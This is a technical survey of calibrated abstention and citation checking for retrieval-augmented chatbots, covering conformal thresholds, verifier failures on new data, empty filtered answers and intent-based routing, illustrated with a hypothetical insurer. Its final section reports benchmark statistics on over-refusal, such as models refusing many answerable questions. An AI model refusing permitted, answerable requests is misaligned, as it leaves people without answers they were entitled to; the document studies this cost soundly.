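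Testing hundreds of pairs this way would let some unsafe ones pass by luck. Jia and colleagues therefore limit the total chance of passing any unsafe pair, to 10% for example, and start with one promising pair. When a pair passes, its share of that 10% goes to slightly more permissive neighbors. Of the pairs that pass, the system uses the one that lets it show the most answers. The true error rate among the answers shown is then within the limit with probability at least 90%. Unlike Goo's guarantee, which averages over possible samples, this one limits the chance that an unlucky sample leads the system to use an unsafe pair.

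On TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, a small Llama model using the method with a 15% error limit gave 2,073 correct answers, compared with 1,876 when it always used retrieval and 1,371 when it never did. The measured error rate was 13.8%, within the limit. On SQuAD v2, where the model could rarely meet the limit without retrieval, always retrieving did slightly better than the method.

However, Jia and colleagues mainly counted an answer as correct if its wording was similar enough to a reference answer. An answer from the model's training could pass without any source, so their guarantee covers correctness but not support. A similarity test might also accept "30 days" in place of "14 days", because the rest of the sentence is the same.

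A system can meet one of the three promises but not another, even when everyone agrees on which claims have support. The table shows three invented systems that each give 1,000 answers. The target for each promise is 90%, so at most 10% of the answers shown may contain an unsupported claim.

| System | Unsupported claims caught | Answers with no unsupported claim left, including empty ones | Answers shown with an unsupported claim |
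|---|---|---|---|
| Careful writer, weak verifier: one claim per answer, 20 unsupported | 10 of 20 (50%) | 990 of 1,000 (99%) | 10 of 990 (1%) |
| Careless writer, strict verifier: one claim per answer, 400 unsupported | 360 of 400 (90%) | 960 of 1,000 (96%) | 40 of 140 (29%) |
| Long answers: two unsupported claims in each | 1,800 of 2,000 (90%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |

The careful writer's system misses half of its errors, but it makes so few that users rarely see one. The strict verifier catches 90% of errors but also withholds 500 of the 600 sound answers, so errors make up a large share of the answers it releases. In the long answers, the 200 unsupported claims that pass the check are each in a different answer.

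A low rate of unsupported claims among the answers shown guarantees a rate at least as low across all answers, because withheld answers count as free of unsupported claims. A low rate across all answers does not guarantee a low rate among those shown, and the two rates do differ in real systems. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied conformal factuality to a system that searches up to three times per question. They tested two models on three collections of 60 questions each, using half of each collection to set the threshold and half to test it, and repeated the split 100 times.

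In six tests with a 95% target, 95.8% to 97.2% of filtered answers had no unsupported claim, compared with 56% to 76% before filtering. But the filter removed 69% to 96% of the claims and, in most tests, left more than half of the answers empty.

GPT-4o-mini's answers to Natural Questions, a collection of real Google searches, are the clearest example. After filtering, 96.4% of the answers had no unsupported claim, but only 9.7% had any claims. Out of 1,000 answers, 903 would be empty and 97 would have some text. About 36 of those 97, or 37%, would contain an unsupported claim. Rehman and Yeh report that 71.7% of the non-empty answers were fully supported, which is higher than the 63% implied by this calculation, probably because they averaged the rates from separate splits.

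Raising the target from 80% to 95% barely improved those answers. The share of non-empty answers fell from 64.6% to 9.7%, while the share of these that were fully supported rose only from 70.3% to 71.7%. This may be because the scoring method measured how similar a claim was to a document and how similar the document was to the question, so an unsupported claim on the right topic could get a high score. On TriviaQA, the same model did much better with the 95% target. It gave non-empty answers 48% of the time, and 95% of those were fully supported. All these figures are rough because each split had only 30 test questions.

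A low error rate among the answers shown doesn't guarantee the lowest expected loss. Suppose the insurer's chatbot shows 950 answers that are certainly right and 50 that each have a 20% chance of being wrong. The average error rate is 1%, which meets a 1% limit. But if *L*/*a* = 100, the expected loss from showing the 50 doubtful answers is 1,000*a*, compared with 50*a* from withholding them. Chow's rule would withhold them because it applies to each answer separately. Averages can also hide differences between groups of questions. Rubashevskii and colleagues found that, with a single threshold for two topics, answers about inventions were correct more often than the target, while answers about landmarks were correct less often.

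### Limits of the guarantees

All of these guarantees depend on the labels. Mohri and Hashimoto state that theirs holds for any definition of entailment, whether the judge is an expert, a paid online worker or an automatic fact-checker. This makes the method flexible, but the guarantee covers only what the judge would call correct. In Rehman and Yeh's study, the model that wrote the answers also labeled the claims, so any claim it wrongly labeled as supported would count as supported.

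Overlooking unsupported citations is more dangerous than wrongly labeling sound ones as unsupported. If the insurer's staff mislabel some sound citations, those citations will probably have high scores, which raises the threshold and creates extra work for reviewers. But suppose the staff find 99 unsupported citations and overlook another 11, all of which score above the threshold and come from refund replies that omit the exception. The system catches 90 of the 99 errors they know about, but only 82% of all 110. More labeling won't fix this if the staff keep overlooking the same kind of error.

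The guarantees also require new cases to resemble the labeled ones. If the insurer rewrites its pages or changes its writing model, new errors may get higher scores than the old ones did, and the proof no longer applies. Reusing labeled data can cause a similar problem. If a developer tries several verifiers on the same 99 citations and keeps the one with the best result, the choice is partly luck. Jia and colleagues avoid this by choosing the starting pair with 40% of their labeled questions and testing on the rest.

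None of these guarantees covers a condition that the verifier never scores, such as the exception missing from the refund reply. To cover omissions, the insurer could score how well each reply includes the conditions on the page, collect replies that people have labeled incomplete, and set a conformal threshold on that score. But the threshold would wrongly flag many complete replies if the score detected omissions poorly. Most of the judges that Fox and colleagues tested on medical notes did little better than chance at detecting omissions. If a score is no better than chance, a threshold that catches 90% of incomplete replies will also flag about 90% of complete ones.

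## Tests of thresholds on new data

A threshold that meets its target on one set of labeled answers may miss it on another. Several teams have tested thresholds on new errors that don't resemble the labeled ones. The thresholds often missed their targets by a wide margin, and correcting this usually meant showing far fewer answers or sending far more citations to reviewers.

### Error against answer rate

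A system can reach a low error rate by answering almost nothing, so researchers move the threshold through its range and plot the error rate among the answers shown against the answer rate, the share of questions answered. Many papers call this a risk-coverage curve. Raising the threshold lowers the answer rate and, if the scores are informative, the error rate. If the scores are random, the curve is flat because the withheld answers are no worse than those shown. A fair comparison of two systems uses the same answer rate, not the same threshold, since a score of 0.8 can mean different things in each.

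*Trust or Abstain?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a full sweep of this kind. Its system, SABER, has a language model answer each question twice, once from memory and once from a supplied document. Two small predictors read the model's internal activations and estimate the probability that each answer is right. SABER gives the answer with the higher probability, or abstains if both probabilities are below the threshold. The table shows part of the sweep for Llama-3.1-8B. The last two columns can be calculated from the two before them.

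| Threshold | Answer rate | Error among shown answers | Right answers, as a share of all questions | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 84.0% | 27.1% | 61.2% | 22.8% |
| 0.25 | 76.0% | 22.1% | 59.2% | 16.8% |
| 0.50 | 65.1% | 16.3% | 54.5% | 10.6% |
| 0.75 | 55.2% | 12.0% | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| 0.95 | 41.2% | 7.8% | 38.0% | 3.2% |

Raising the threshold from 0.05 to 0.50 is worthwhile if errors are at all harmful. Out of 1,000 questions, it withholds about 122 wrong answers and 67 right ones. Raising it further to 0.95 withholds only 74 more wrong answers but 165 more right ones. The predictors are also overconfident at the top of the scale. If their probabilities were calibrated, at most 5% of the answers shown at a threshold of 0.95 would be wrong, but 7.8% were.

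The best prompting method in the comparison was to tell the model to judge the document's reliability and to reply "I don't know" if it couldn't answer accurately. The model then answered 59.8% of the questions and got 28.8% of those wrong. SABER answered nearly the same share, 60.8%, and got 14.3% of those wrong. At least one of the two answers was right for about 60% of the questions, so a perfect predictor could have answered all of those without an error.

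"Wrong" here means the answer didn't match a reference answer. A right answer from memory counts as right even if the document contradicts it, so the curve doesn't measure whether the documents support the answers. The training and test questions also came from the same datasets. When Zhu and colleagues left one dataset out of training and tested on it, accuracy usually fell by a few points, but it fell by 25 points for Llama-3.1-8B on ConflictBank, whose documents have an unusual format. The system had to answer every question in that test, so the result doesn't show how much the curve would change on a new dataset.

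### Thresholds set on easy errors

Goo and colleagues tested their conformal threshold for citations on both familiar and unfamiliar errors. They set it with QASA, the collection of questions about research papers that they also used to test re-attribution. To create unsupported citations, they paired answers with other passages from the same paper. They repeatedly split this collection into one part for setting the threshold and another for testing it. The share of unsupported citations caught matched the targets of 90%, 94% and 98%, as the theory predicts. With the 90% target, the threshold flagged only 3.3% of citations for review in answers written with OpenScholar's prompts and 6.1% in those written with PaperQA2's.

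They then applied the same thresholds to the 71 human-labeled contradicted claims from SciFact.

| Target catch rate | Threshold | Caught in QASA | Caught in SciFact (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.42 | 90% | 37% (26–48%) |
| 94% | 0.47 | 94% | 44% (33–55%) |
| 98% | 0.63 | 98% | 61% (49–71%) |

The insurer could easily make the same mistake. Finding real citation errors takes staff time, so a developer might create artificial ones by pairing correct refund replies with random passages, such as a paragraph on storm damage. The verifier gives these pairs low scores because the reply and the passage have little in common. But a reply with a real citation error is more likely to cite a passage about refunds. If the reply gives 30 days and the cited page gives 14, the shared subject and wording raise the score. A threshold just high enough to catch the storm-damage pairs will let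 the 30-day reply through.

The verifier's average score was 0.20 for the unsupported QASA pairs and 0.50 for the contradicted SciFact claims, and Goo and colleagues attribute the missed errors to this difference in difficulty. That is probably only part of the explanation, because supported claims also scored higher in SciFact, averaging 0.83 compared with 0.54 in QASA. Both averages were about 0.3 higher in SciFact, so another difference between the collections, such as the wording of the claims, may have raised scores in general. In either case, the insurer can't safely use a threshold chosen on another collection.

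Recalibrating on the SciFact claims raised the threshold to 0.83 and the catch rate to 90%, but the new threshold flagged about 46% of the citations in the agents' answers. For a report with 200 citations, a reviewer would have to check about 92 of them, instead of 7 to 12. The supported SciFact claims score 0.83 on average, so a threshold that high is bound to flag many good citations. More labels won't reduce these false alarms, but a verifier that better separates supported claims from unsupported ones would. The 90% catch rate also seems to have been measured on the same 71 claims used to set the threshold, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

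Goo and colleagues consider contradicted claims close to the hardest case and expect the catch rate in practice to be between 37% and 90%. Claims that leave out a qualification could be even harder to catch, because they can score close to 1.

They advise labeling at least 200 flagged citations from the system in use and recalculating the threshold. But the system flags only low-scoring citations, so this sample would contain none of the errors that the current threshold misses, and the new threshold could never be higher than the old one. The insurer's staff should instead label a random sample of all citations, although this takes more work. If 5% of citations are unsupported, a random sample of 200 contains about 10 errors, and a 90% target then sets the threshold at the highest score among those errors. Collecting 200 errors would take about 4,000 labels.

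A threshold can also become unsuitable when errors become more or less common. *HalluScan* chose thresholds in one subject area to maximize F1, a measure that combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors caught, and tested them on other areas. Of 200 scientific answers, 186 contained hallucinations, compared with 5 of 200 commonsense answers. Thresholds from areas with many errors were nearly useless on the commonsense answers, with an F1 of 0.06, because flagging every answer would give 0.05. A high F1 in areas with many errors isn't strong evidence that a threshold works either, because flagging every scientific answer would give 0.96.

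Sometimes a detector's scores separate hallucinated from sound answers less well on new data, and then no threshold can restore the original performance. *Grounding Probes* (2026) trained detectors on one collection of hallucinations, RAGTruth, and tested them on another, HaluEval. It measured how often a detector ranked a hallucinated answer as more suspect than a sound one, where guessing gives 0.5. The result was 0.84 to 0.94 for question answering but only 0.64 to 0.70 for summaries, depending on the model that supplied the internal signals. RAGTruth includes summaries, so training on the same type of task did not ensure good performance on new data.

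### Empty answers

Some thresholds meet their target by deleting nearly all of an answer. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined Mohri and Hashimoto's method, which removes low-scoring claims from an answer. The model writing the answers received reference text meant to be sufficient for each question, so an empty answer was always a failure, even though the usual measure counts it as a success.

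The researchers proposed four other measures. Suppose the insurer's chatbot writes 100 answers, and 75 of them contain what the customer needs to know. The filter leaves 40 answers empty. Of the 60 that remain, 54 contain no false claims and 30 still contain what the customer needs to know.

| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical factuality (the usual measure) | Answers with no false claim left, including empty ones | 94 of 100 (94%) |
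| Non-empty rate | Answers with at least one claim left | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Non-vacuous empirical factuality | Non-empty answers with no false claim | 54 of 60 (90%) |
| Sufficient correctness | Answers with enough correct information for the question | 30 of 100 (30%) |
| Conditional sufficient correctness | Answers that were sufficient before filtering and still are | 30 of 75 (40%) |

The last measure shows only the harm done by the filter. In the example, 25 answers were inadequate before filtering, and the filter made another 45 inadequate. A developer who saw only the 94% would miss both problems. The two measures of sufficiency could also reveal a dropped exception, but only if the judge treats the exception as part of what the customer needs.

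Chen and colleagues tested the filter on biographies, competition mathematics and real search questions. At high targets, it kept few of the true claims in the biographies, whichever type of verifier supplied the scores. Rehman and Yeh found a similar loss.

Thresholds need to be set again for each new writing model, because they missed their factuality targets when the data changed. One test used 50 of Mohri and Hashimoto's labeled GPT-4 examples to set thresholds, then applied them to answers from small open models. Factuality often fell below the target, with a large drop in mathematics. Some entailment classifiers stayed on target with Qwen3-4B, but they kept few true claims, and their advantage did not carry over reliably to other models.

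In another test, GPT-5-nano rewrote 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in the answers as plausible false ones, which the researchers call distractors. Factuality fell sharply as the share rose. Even a moderate share can cause a sharp fall because one false claim makes the whole answer count as non-factual. If a filtered answer keeps four claims, and each independently has a 25% chance of being a falsehood the verifier can't recognize, the answer has a 68% chance of containing at least one such falsehood.

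Adding enough distractors to the calibration data brought factuality back to the target, but it also left many more answers empty. When distractors made up 25% of the test claims but only 10% of the calibration claims, factuality stayed far below the target. A developer won't know the right share in advance. The test was deliberately severe, because the team kept only false claims that a language model accepted as something it might have written. It is more like switching to a much worse writing model than like gradual change.

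GPT-5-nano also supplied the labels. On 200 claims from the biographies, it agreed with each of two graduate students about 77% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 73% of the time. A 95% target in this study is therefore measured against labels that careful readers would often dispute.

### A live test with missing evidence

In the tests by Chen and colleagues, the evidence was always available to the model. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested a calibrated check on a system that had to find its own evidence.

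For each claim, their method selects two sets of passages, one that may support the claim and one that may contradict it. If the search results contain a supporting passage, the supporting set should have a 90% chance of including at least one, and the same applies to contradicting passages. They calibrated the method on VitaminC, a collection that pairs claims with different versions of the same Wikipedia paragraph. One claim is that there were fewer than 40,626 confirmed coronavirus cases on a certain date. The count is 40,625 in one version of the paragraph and 40,627 in another, so the method should put the first version in the supporting set and the second in the contradicting set. On 2,000 new VitaminC claims, the actual rates were 92.1% for supporting passages and 92.9% for contradicting ones.

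The method then takes its verdict from the set with the highest-scoring passage. If one set is empty, the other determines the verdict. The method abstains only if both sets are empty or their highest scores are tied.

For the live test, Jenkins and Cardei rephrased 60 VitaminC claims as questions. For each question, a word-matching search returned eight passages from a pool of 15,000. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote the answers and split them into 194 claims. Claude Fable 5 then labeled which passages supported or contradicted each claim.

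The search found no supporting passage for 176 of the 194 claims, but the method labeled 54.5% of those 176 as supported. It did not abstain on any of the 142 claims that had neither a supporting nor a contradicting passage. The calibrated sets worked well where evidence existed, including a supporting passage for 17 of the 18 claims that had one and a contradicting passage for 35 of the 36 that had one.

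The calibration was sound, but it limits only the chance of leaving out good evidence. It does not limit the chance of including irrelevant passages when there is no good evidence. The threshold had to be low enough to admit supporting passages with poor scores, and on VitaminC a passage needed a support score of only about 0.08. With eight passages per question, at least one is likely to meet such a low threshold even if all are irrelevant. If each irrelevant passage has a 30% chance of entering at least one of the two sets, independently of the others, the chance that both sets stay empty is 0.7⁸, or about 6%.

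This problem was easy to miss on VitaminC because every claim in the calibration test had evidence on at least one side. On FEVER, where about a third of the claims had none, the same method abstained on 73% of the claims without evidence, but it used a stricter threshold of about 0.6 and a verifier trained on FEVER data. Requiring one set to beat the other by a larger margin does not reliably fix the problem. Among the VitaminC claims that got a verdict, a larger margin raised accuracy from 90.1% to 92.9% with the standard verifier but lowered it from 51.6% to 36.3% with a weaker one, because the weaker verifier's most confident verdicts were often wrong.

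The live test is too small to estimate how often such a system would mislead people. Its claims were also unusual, since 170 of the 194 were remarks about missing context, such as a statement that the passages don't give a figure. In many cases the writing model apparently produced these remarks because the search had failed, and the check then treated them as factual claims to verify. Calling such a remark "supported" may do a reader little harm, but a system that relied on these verdicts to decide when to abstain would not have abstained for any of the 142 claims without evidence. It needs a separate check for sufficient evidence, with a threshold set on examples where the evidence is missing.

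### Judging passages together

In *SURE-RAG*, Qiu, Han and Huang (2026) built a check of this kind that uses all the retrieved passages to decide whether they support an answer, refute it or are insufficient. The earlier question about the coup in the DR Congo's capital, for example, needs two documents. If the search finds only the one that dates the coup, that passage may still get a high support score, so a system that uses the highest score could accept the answer. If a system averages the scores instead, one clear contradiction counts for little among several irrelevant passages.

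SURE-RAG first uses a small classifier to estimate whether each passage supports the answer, contradicts it or does neither. It summarizes these estimates in a few numbers, including the strongest support, the strongest contradiction, the disagreement between passages and the classifier's uncertainty. It can also use the search system's own relevance scores. A logistic regression turns these numbers into a probability for each of the three labels. The final score is

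*s* = *P*(supported) − β*u*

where *u* combines the signs of uncertainty, conflict and missing evidence, and β sets how much they count. If *P*(supported) is 0.90, *u* is 0.40 and β is 0.25, the score is 0.80. The system answers only if "supported" is the most likely label and *s* reaches the threshold.

The team tested it on 4,026 examples made from 900 questions that need facts from more than one document. Some examples had all the necessary evidence, while others lacked a necessary fact or had only related or irrelevant passages. In the rest, the team had changed the answer so that the evidence contradicted it. The table gives the average F1 across the three labels, where 1 is perfect.

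| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Averaging the passage scores | 0.652 |
| GPT-4o as judge, on a sample of 438 | 0.728 |
| SURE-RAG without the search scores | 0.837 |
| One classifier that reads all the passages at once | 0.889 |
| SURE-RAG | 0.895 |
| SURE-RAG after calibration | 0.908 |

The search scores in this test should be treated with caution because they came from the way the researchers had built the examples. When ordinary word-matching scores replaced them, SURE-RAG reached 0.835, well above averaging but below the single classifier that reads everything at once. Removing the measures of disagreement or conflict did not lower the result. The test therefore supports judging passages together but provides little evidence that these measures help.

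When the system had to answer 30% of the questions, 16.4% of the answers it showed lacked sufficient support, compared with 25.9% for averaging. The two methods were nearly equal at answer rates of 50% and 70%, but the 30% result is more informative. The reported rates imply that only about a third of the answers had sufficient support, so even a perfect method would have error rates of about 35% at the 50% answer rate and 53% at the 70% rate, but would make no errors at the 30% rate. Calibration made the probabilities more accurate, but the error rate when answering 30% of the questions was almost unchanged at 16.7%. When Qiu and colleagues instead set a strict limit on the error rate, the system answered too few questions to be useful.

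The SURE-RAG paper also checks whether a system could do well on its examples by using shortcuts. A program that looked only at word overlap scored 0.610, about two-thirds of SURE-RAG's result, so the examples contain some clues unrelated to meaning. Shortcuts worked much better on an earlier version made from SciFact, where programs that looked only at word overlap, only at length or only at the evidence without the answer outperformed the model meant to judge support. The paper keeps that version only as a warning.

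Another check kept the question and answer the same but replaced the full evidence with weaker evidence. The probability of "supported" fell every time, by an average of 0.80 when the new passages were irrelevant but only 0.42 when they lacked some of the necessary evidence. Partial evidence is therefore more dangerous than irrelevant evidence, because a smaller fall is more likely to leave an answer above the threshold.

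SURE-RAG did poorly on HaluBench, a separate collection with longer and more natural answers. Its F1 for detecting unsafe answers was 0.334, compared with 0.739 for GPT-4o and 0.486 for the best simple way of combining passage scores. Qiu and colleagues conclude that judging sufficiency and detecting natural hallucinations are distinct problems. HaluBench does label its answers differently, but SURE-RAG was also trained on artificial examples and may have failed to generalize. GPT-4o had scored lower than SURE-RAG on those examples, so a developer who chose a verifier from the first test alone could have picked the wrong one.

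## Stricter thresholds for high-risk questions

A threshold set on a chatbot's own traffic can also fail for some types of question. Most of the insurer's customers ask about opening hours or forms, so a threshold set on all their questions mainly reflects those topics and may work badly for the few questions about refunds. The usual remedy is to sort questions by intent and apply stricter rules to high-risk intents, where a wrong answer has serious consequences. This can greatly reduce errors on those questions, but it requires many labeled examples and makes the chatbot withhold many correct answers.

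### The design, step by step

A system can classify each question before it searches. *chATLAS* (2026) describes an assistant for physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, in which one call to a language model sorts each request into one of a few intents. Most requests go on to ordinary retrieval, but if someone asks who holds a post, the assistant points to the official appointment database instead of inferring the answer from documents. The assistant records each routing decision with a confidence score so that its developers can look for misrouted questions. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a support assistant at a government agency that keeps some requests for live data, such as a person's fiscal code, away from the language model, because a small model might present a value from an old support ticket as current.

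The intent then determines the threshold and the checks. The insurer might choose these settings:

| Intent | Threshold | Extra checks | If the answer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | 0.80 | None | Link to the branch page |
| Refunds and cancellation | 0.99 | Is the cited page current? Does the answer state every condition that could change it? | Answer in part, ask for details or pass to staff |
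| Disputed insurance claims | No automatic answer | None | Pass to staff |

The two thresholds come from the cost rule and assume calibrated scores for the whole answer.

Next, the system searches, writes an answer and checks it. This final check needs the retrieved passages as well as the answer. In *SAFESHIELD*, Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary (2026) tested a design for small language models with separate decisions on whether to accept a request, how to handle it, whether the evidence is sufficient and whether to release the answer. When they withheld the evidence from the release decision without changing the check itself, its accuracy fell from 96.0% to 69.5%.

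If every claim passes, the chatbot answers. If only some pass, it can answer in part: "You can cancel for a full refund if you have made no insurance claim. I can't confirm when the money will arrive." If the customer can supply the missing fact, such as whether she has a home or car policy, the chatbot asks for it. Otherwise it passes the question to a person.

A refusal is more useful if it gives a reason. The system in *PassiveQA* (2026) distinguishes between cases where its documents don't cover the topic and cases where they do but lack a detail that the user can't supply. A customer can then look elsewhere if the topic is missing, and the insurer can see which page to improve if only a detail is missing.

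Partial answers complicate testing because a hedged reply can count as an answer or as an abstention. In *MARO* (2026), a test of question answering on Korean policy reports, one configuration gave hedged replies to most of the unanswerable questions. If those replies count as abstentions, it correctly declined most of these questions, but if they count as answers, it wrongly answered most of them. The insurer should decide how to count hedged replies before comparing systems.

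### How one threshold can fail the risky group

Suppose the chatbot makes 1,000 unsupported claims, 950 in ordinary answers and 50 in high-risk ones. A single threshold catches 874 of the ordinary claims (92%) but only 26 of the high-risk ones (52%). The overall catch rate is 90%, which meets the insurer's target. It would still be 87% if the threshold caught none of the high-risk claims.

Noh, Lee and colleagues looked for such gaps in medical answers in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026). They compared Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, which uses one threshold, with their own method, MACI, which sets a separate threshold for each group. The target was for 80% of answers to contain no false claims after filtering.

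| Group of answers | One threshold | MACI |
|---|---|---|
| All | 80% | 80% |
| Low risk of false claims | 84% | 79% |
| Medium risk of false claims | 83% | 79% |
| High risk of false claims | 73% | 80% |
| Questions seeking information | 81% | 80% |
| Questions seeking interpretation | 80% | 79% |
| Questions about what to do | 79% | 80% |

The single threshold met the target overall but missed it by seven points for the answers most likely to contain false claims. However, "risk" in this study means the chance of a false claim, not the harm it would do. The last three groups are closer to the groups a router would use, and the single threshold was within a point of the target for them. The catch rate therefore isn't always worse for intents where errors do more harm, and the insurer has to measure whether refund errors are harder to catch. Even if they aren't, refunds may need their own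 threshold because the insurer wants a higher target for them.

MACI also keeps far more of each answer. It uses three language models to estimate how likely each claim is to be true, combines their estimates and sorts the claims from most to least likely. It then multiplies the probabilities one by one and stops before the product falls below the group's threshold, which it sets by conformal calibration. With probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, the products are 0.98, 0.93, 0.84 and 0.59, so a threshold of 0.80 keeps the first three claims. This example omits a small random adjustment that MACI makes at the cut-off.

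MACI kept 71% of the claims in the medical answers at a target of 80%, 50% at 90% and 30% at 95%. The single threshold kept 6%, 2% and 1%. In the group most prone to false claims, MACI kept 64%, 41% and 26%. The improvement probably comes from its scores and multiplication rule, since guarantees for separate groups usually make a filter remove more claims.

The three models judged each claim without any documents, so these results measure whether claims are true, not whether sources support them. The answers came mainly from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are now old. The group guarantee also weakened when the data changed. When the team calibrated MACI on easier questions and tested it on harder ones, the share of answers that met the standard was only 65% to 77% across the risk groups, below the 80% target. Giving more weight to calibration questions that resembled the new ones helped in most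 cases, but at that target the high-risk group's rate fell from 77% to 75%. This correction also removed many more claims in some cases. At the 90% target, the share of claims kept in the medium-risk group fell from 55% to 27%.

### Labels for each group

Each group needs its own minimum of 99 labeled errors for a 99% catch rate. The insurer needs 99 unsupported claims about refunds, and errors about opening hours don't count. With fewer, the system has to flag every refund claim. In general, a group needs at least 1/α − 1 labeled errors, which is 9 for a 90% target and 19 for a 95% target. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (2026) gives the same limit for image and text classifiers.

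If 5% of claims about refunds are unsupported, the staff have to check about 1,980 of them to find 99 errors. If refunds make up 5% of all claims and the staff sample from all questions, they have to check about 39,600 claims to find the same number of refund errors. They should therefore sample refund questions separately.

The minimum number of labels also gives a noisy threshold, because it depends only on the highest of the 99 scores. The true catch rate is below 97% if all 99 come from the lowest-scoring 97% of errors, which has a probability of 0.97⁹⁹, or about 5%. The chance that it is below 99% is 37%. It takes 299 labeled errors to be 95% confident of a catch rate of at least 99%.

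With smaller groups, the true catch rate is more likely to fall well below the target. *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction with Many Classes* (2023) calculates that with 10 examples and a 90% target, the true rate has an 11% chance of being below 80%. If the insurer created 20 intents with 10 labeled errors each, it should expect about two of them to have a catch rate below 80%, and it wouldn't know which ones.

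Merging intents with similar scores reduces the number of labels needed. One method described in *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* does this automatically and gives each cluster a shared threshold. Classes with too few examples to join a cluster get the threshold for the whole dataset. That is a bad default for a rare high-risk intent, because the overall threshold may be unreliable for that intent. Sending those questions to staff is safer until the insurer has enough labels.

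### Routing errors

A strict threshold applies only to questions that the router recognizes as high-risk. Suppose customers ask 500 high-risk questions and the router recognizes 90% of them. The other 50 go through the ordinary threshold, where customers receive a wrong answer to 5% of questions, compared with 1% under the strict threshold.

| | Questions | Error rate | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|---|
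| Routed correctly | 450 | 1% | 4.5 |
| Routed as ordinary | 50 | 5% | 2.5 |
| Total with routing | 500 | 1.4% | 7 |
| Ordinary threshold for all | 500 | 5% | 25 |

Routing prevents 18 of the 25 expected errors. The misrouted questions, a tenth of the total, cause 2.5 of the 7 remaining errors. Even a perfect check in the strict group would not prevent those 2.5.

The calculation assumes that misrouted questions are no harder than the rest, which may be optimistic. A customer who writes "I've changed my mind about the house thing" could confuse both the router and the search. At an error rate of 15%, misrouted questions would cause 7.5 errors, bringing the total to 12. Wording alone can determine whether a question is treated as high-risk. Google, for example, stopped showing overviews for two searches about liver tests but kept them for close variants.

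Sending ordinary questions to the strict group is less dangerous than the opposite mistake but can happen more often. If customers also ask 9,500 ordinary questions and the router sends 5% of them to the strict group, that adds 475 questions, more than the 450 that belong there. The customers who asked those 475 questions will see more refusals for no benefit.

A sensible compromise is to use the strict rules whenever the router's confidence is low. The insurer can set the cut-off by conformal calibration, using high-risk questions that people have labeled. Labeling these questions takes much less work than labeling unsupported claims, because a person can tell that a question is about a refund without checking any source. If a customer asks about both opening hours and a refund in one message, the system should split the message or apply the strict rules to all of it.

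In *Energy Landscapes Enable Reliable Abstention in Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models for Healthcare*, Shankar, Wong and colleagues (2025) studied a related decision, whether a question falls within a set of guidelines on women's health. They created difficult out-of-scope questions by replacing terms with ones from other specialties, such as "uterus" with "prostate". Their detector is trained to give in-scope questions a low "energy" score and others a high one. Given one question of each kind, it ranked them correctly 96.1% of the time, compared with 95.0% for a standard classifier.

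Many errors remain at a practical threshold, even though both figures sound high. If the study's error measure has its usual meaning, a threshold that accepts 95% of in-scope questions also accepts 23.5% of the difficult out-of-scope ones. The study reports the standard classifier's rate as 33.1% in one place and 35.8% in another.

The choice of training examples mattered more than the choice of detector. The standard classifier, when trained only on easy out-of-scope questions, ranked the difficult pairs correctly 57.7% of the time, not far above guessing. Training only on difficult questions made both detectors bad at rejecting the easy ones. The insurer's router would likewise need training on both unrelated questions and out-of-scope questions that resemble in-scope ones, such as questions about cancelling an appointment. The study used artificial difficult questions and tested whether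 a system should attempt a question, not whether the resulting answer was supported.

### Recommended settings and what they control

Some thresholds suggested for high-risk fields have not been tested in those fields. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) suggests 0.8 as a strict setting for medical advice or legal analysis. Its system, CoRM-RAG, scores each retrieved document by how reliably it leads a model to the right answer when the question contains a false assumption or a distraction. The system abstains if no document reaches the threshold. The score does not measure whether a passage supports a claim.

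The researchers tested abstention on 3,610 general-knowledge questions that they had altered to mislead the model. Accuracy was 52.6% when the system answered every question, 62.0% when it answered 80% of them and 78.0% when it answered half. Out of 1,000 questions, answering only half would withhold about 364 wrong answers and 136 right ones, which is good evidence that the scores are informative. But 22% of the answers given at that level were wrong, and the researchers did not test the 0.8 threshold on medical or legal questions. If the score were a calibrated probability of a right answer, 0.8 would suit a case where an error is five times as bad as a refusal. The insurer used that ratio for questions about opening hours, but it seems far too low for a drug dose.

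Raising the citation threshold in Google Cloud's grounding check from the default of 0.6 to 0.9 produces fewer and stronger citations, but a threshold of 0.9 doesn't mean that 90% of the claims are correct. The developer sends the threshold with each request, so the insurer could use different values for different intents. The service returns scores and citations, and the insurer's own program must remove or withhold anything that fails. To get a score for each claim, the developer has to switch on a separate option.

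In one of the documentation's examples, an answer that drops a small qualification still scores 0.95, and both of its sentences receive citations. The source text states that the sinking of the *Titanic* killed "over 1,500 people", but the answer gives the number as 1500. The missing "over" does no harm here, but the same kind of change turned "most programmes require 6.5" into a firm requirement. Google also recommends dividing long sources into smaller pieces, which could separate the insurer's refund promise from its exception.

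### The cost of refusing

Strict systems withhold many correct answers. In *MARO*, the strictest configuration refused every unanswerable question, but it also refused 18 or 19 of the 90 answerable ones in each run. In about half of those cases, the search had found supporting evidence, so the refusal instruction probably caused the refusals. In the other half, the search had failed, and a looser instruction would only have made guessing more likely.

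*LIT-RAGBench* shows that a small gain in correct abstentions can come with many more needless refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 was the best of 15 models at abstaining when it should. Its scores across the Japanese and English versions work out to 115 correct abstentions out of 120, compared with 110 for GPT-5. But it refused 28 of 108 answerable questions, while GPT-5 refused only 7. A model can also refuse often and still abstain poorly when it should, as Llama-3.1-8B did, refusing 23 answerable questions and getting the lowest abstention score in Japanese. The test is small and the models are more than a year old, so the size of the trade-off may not be the same for newer ones.

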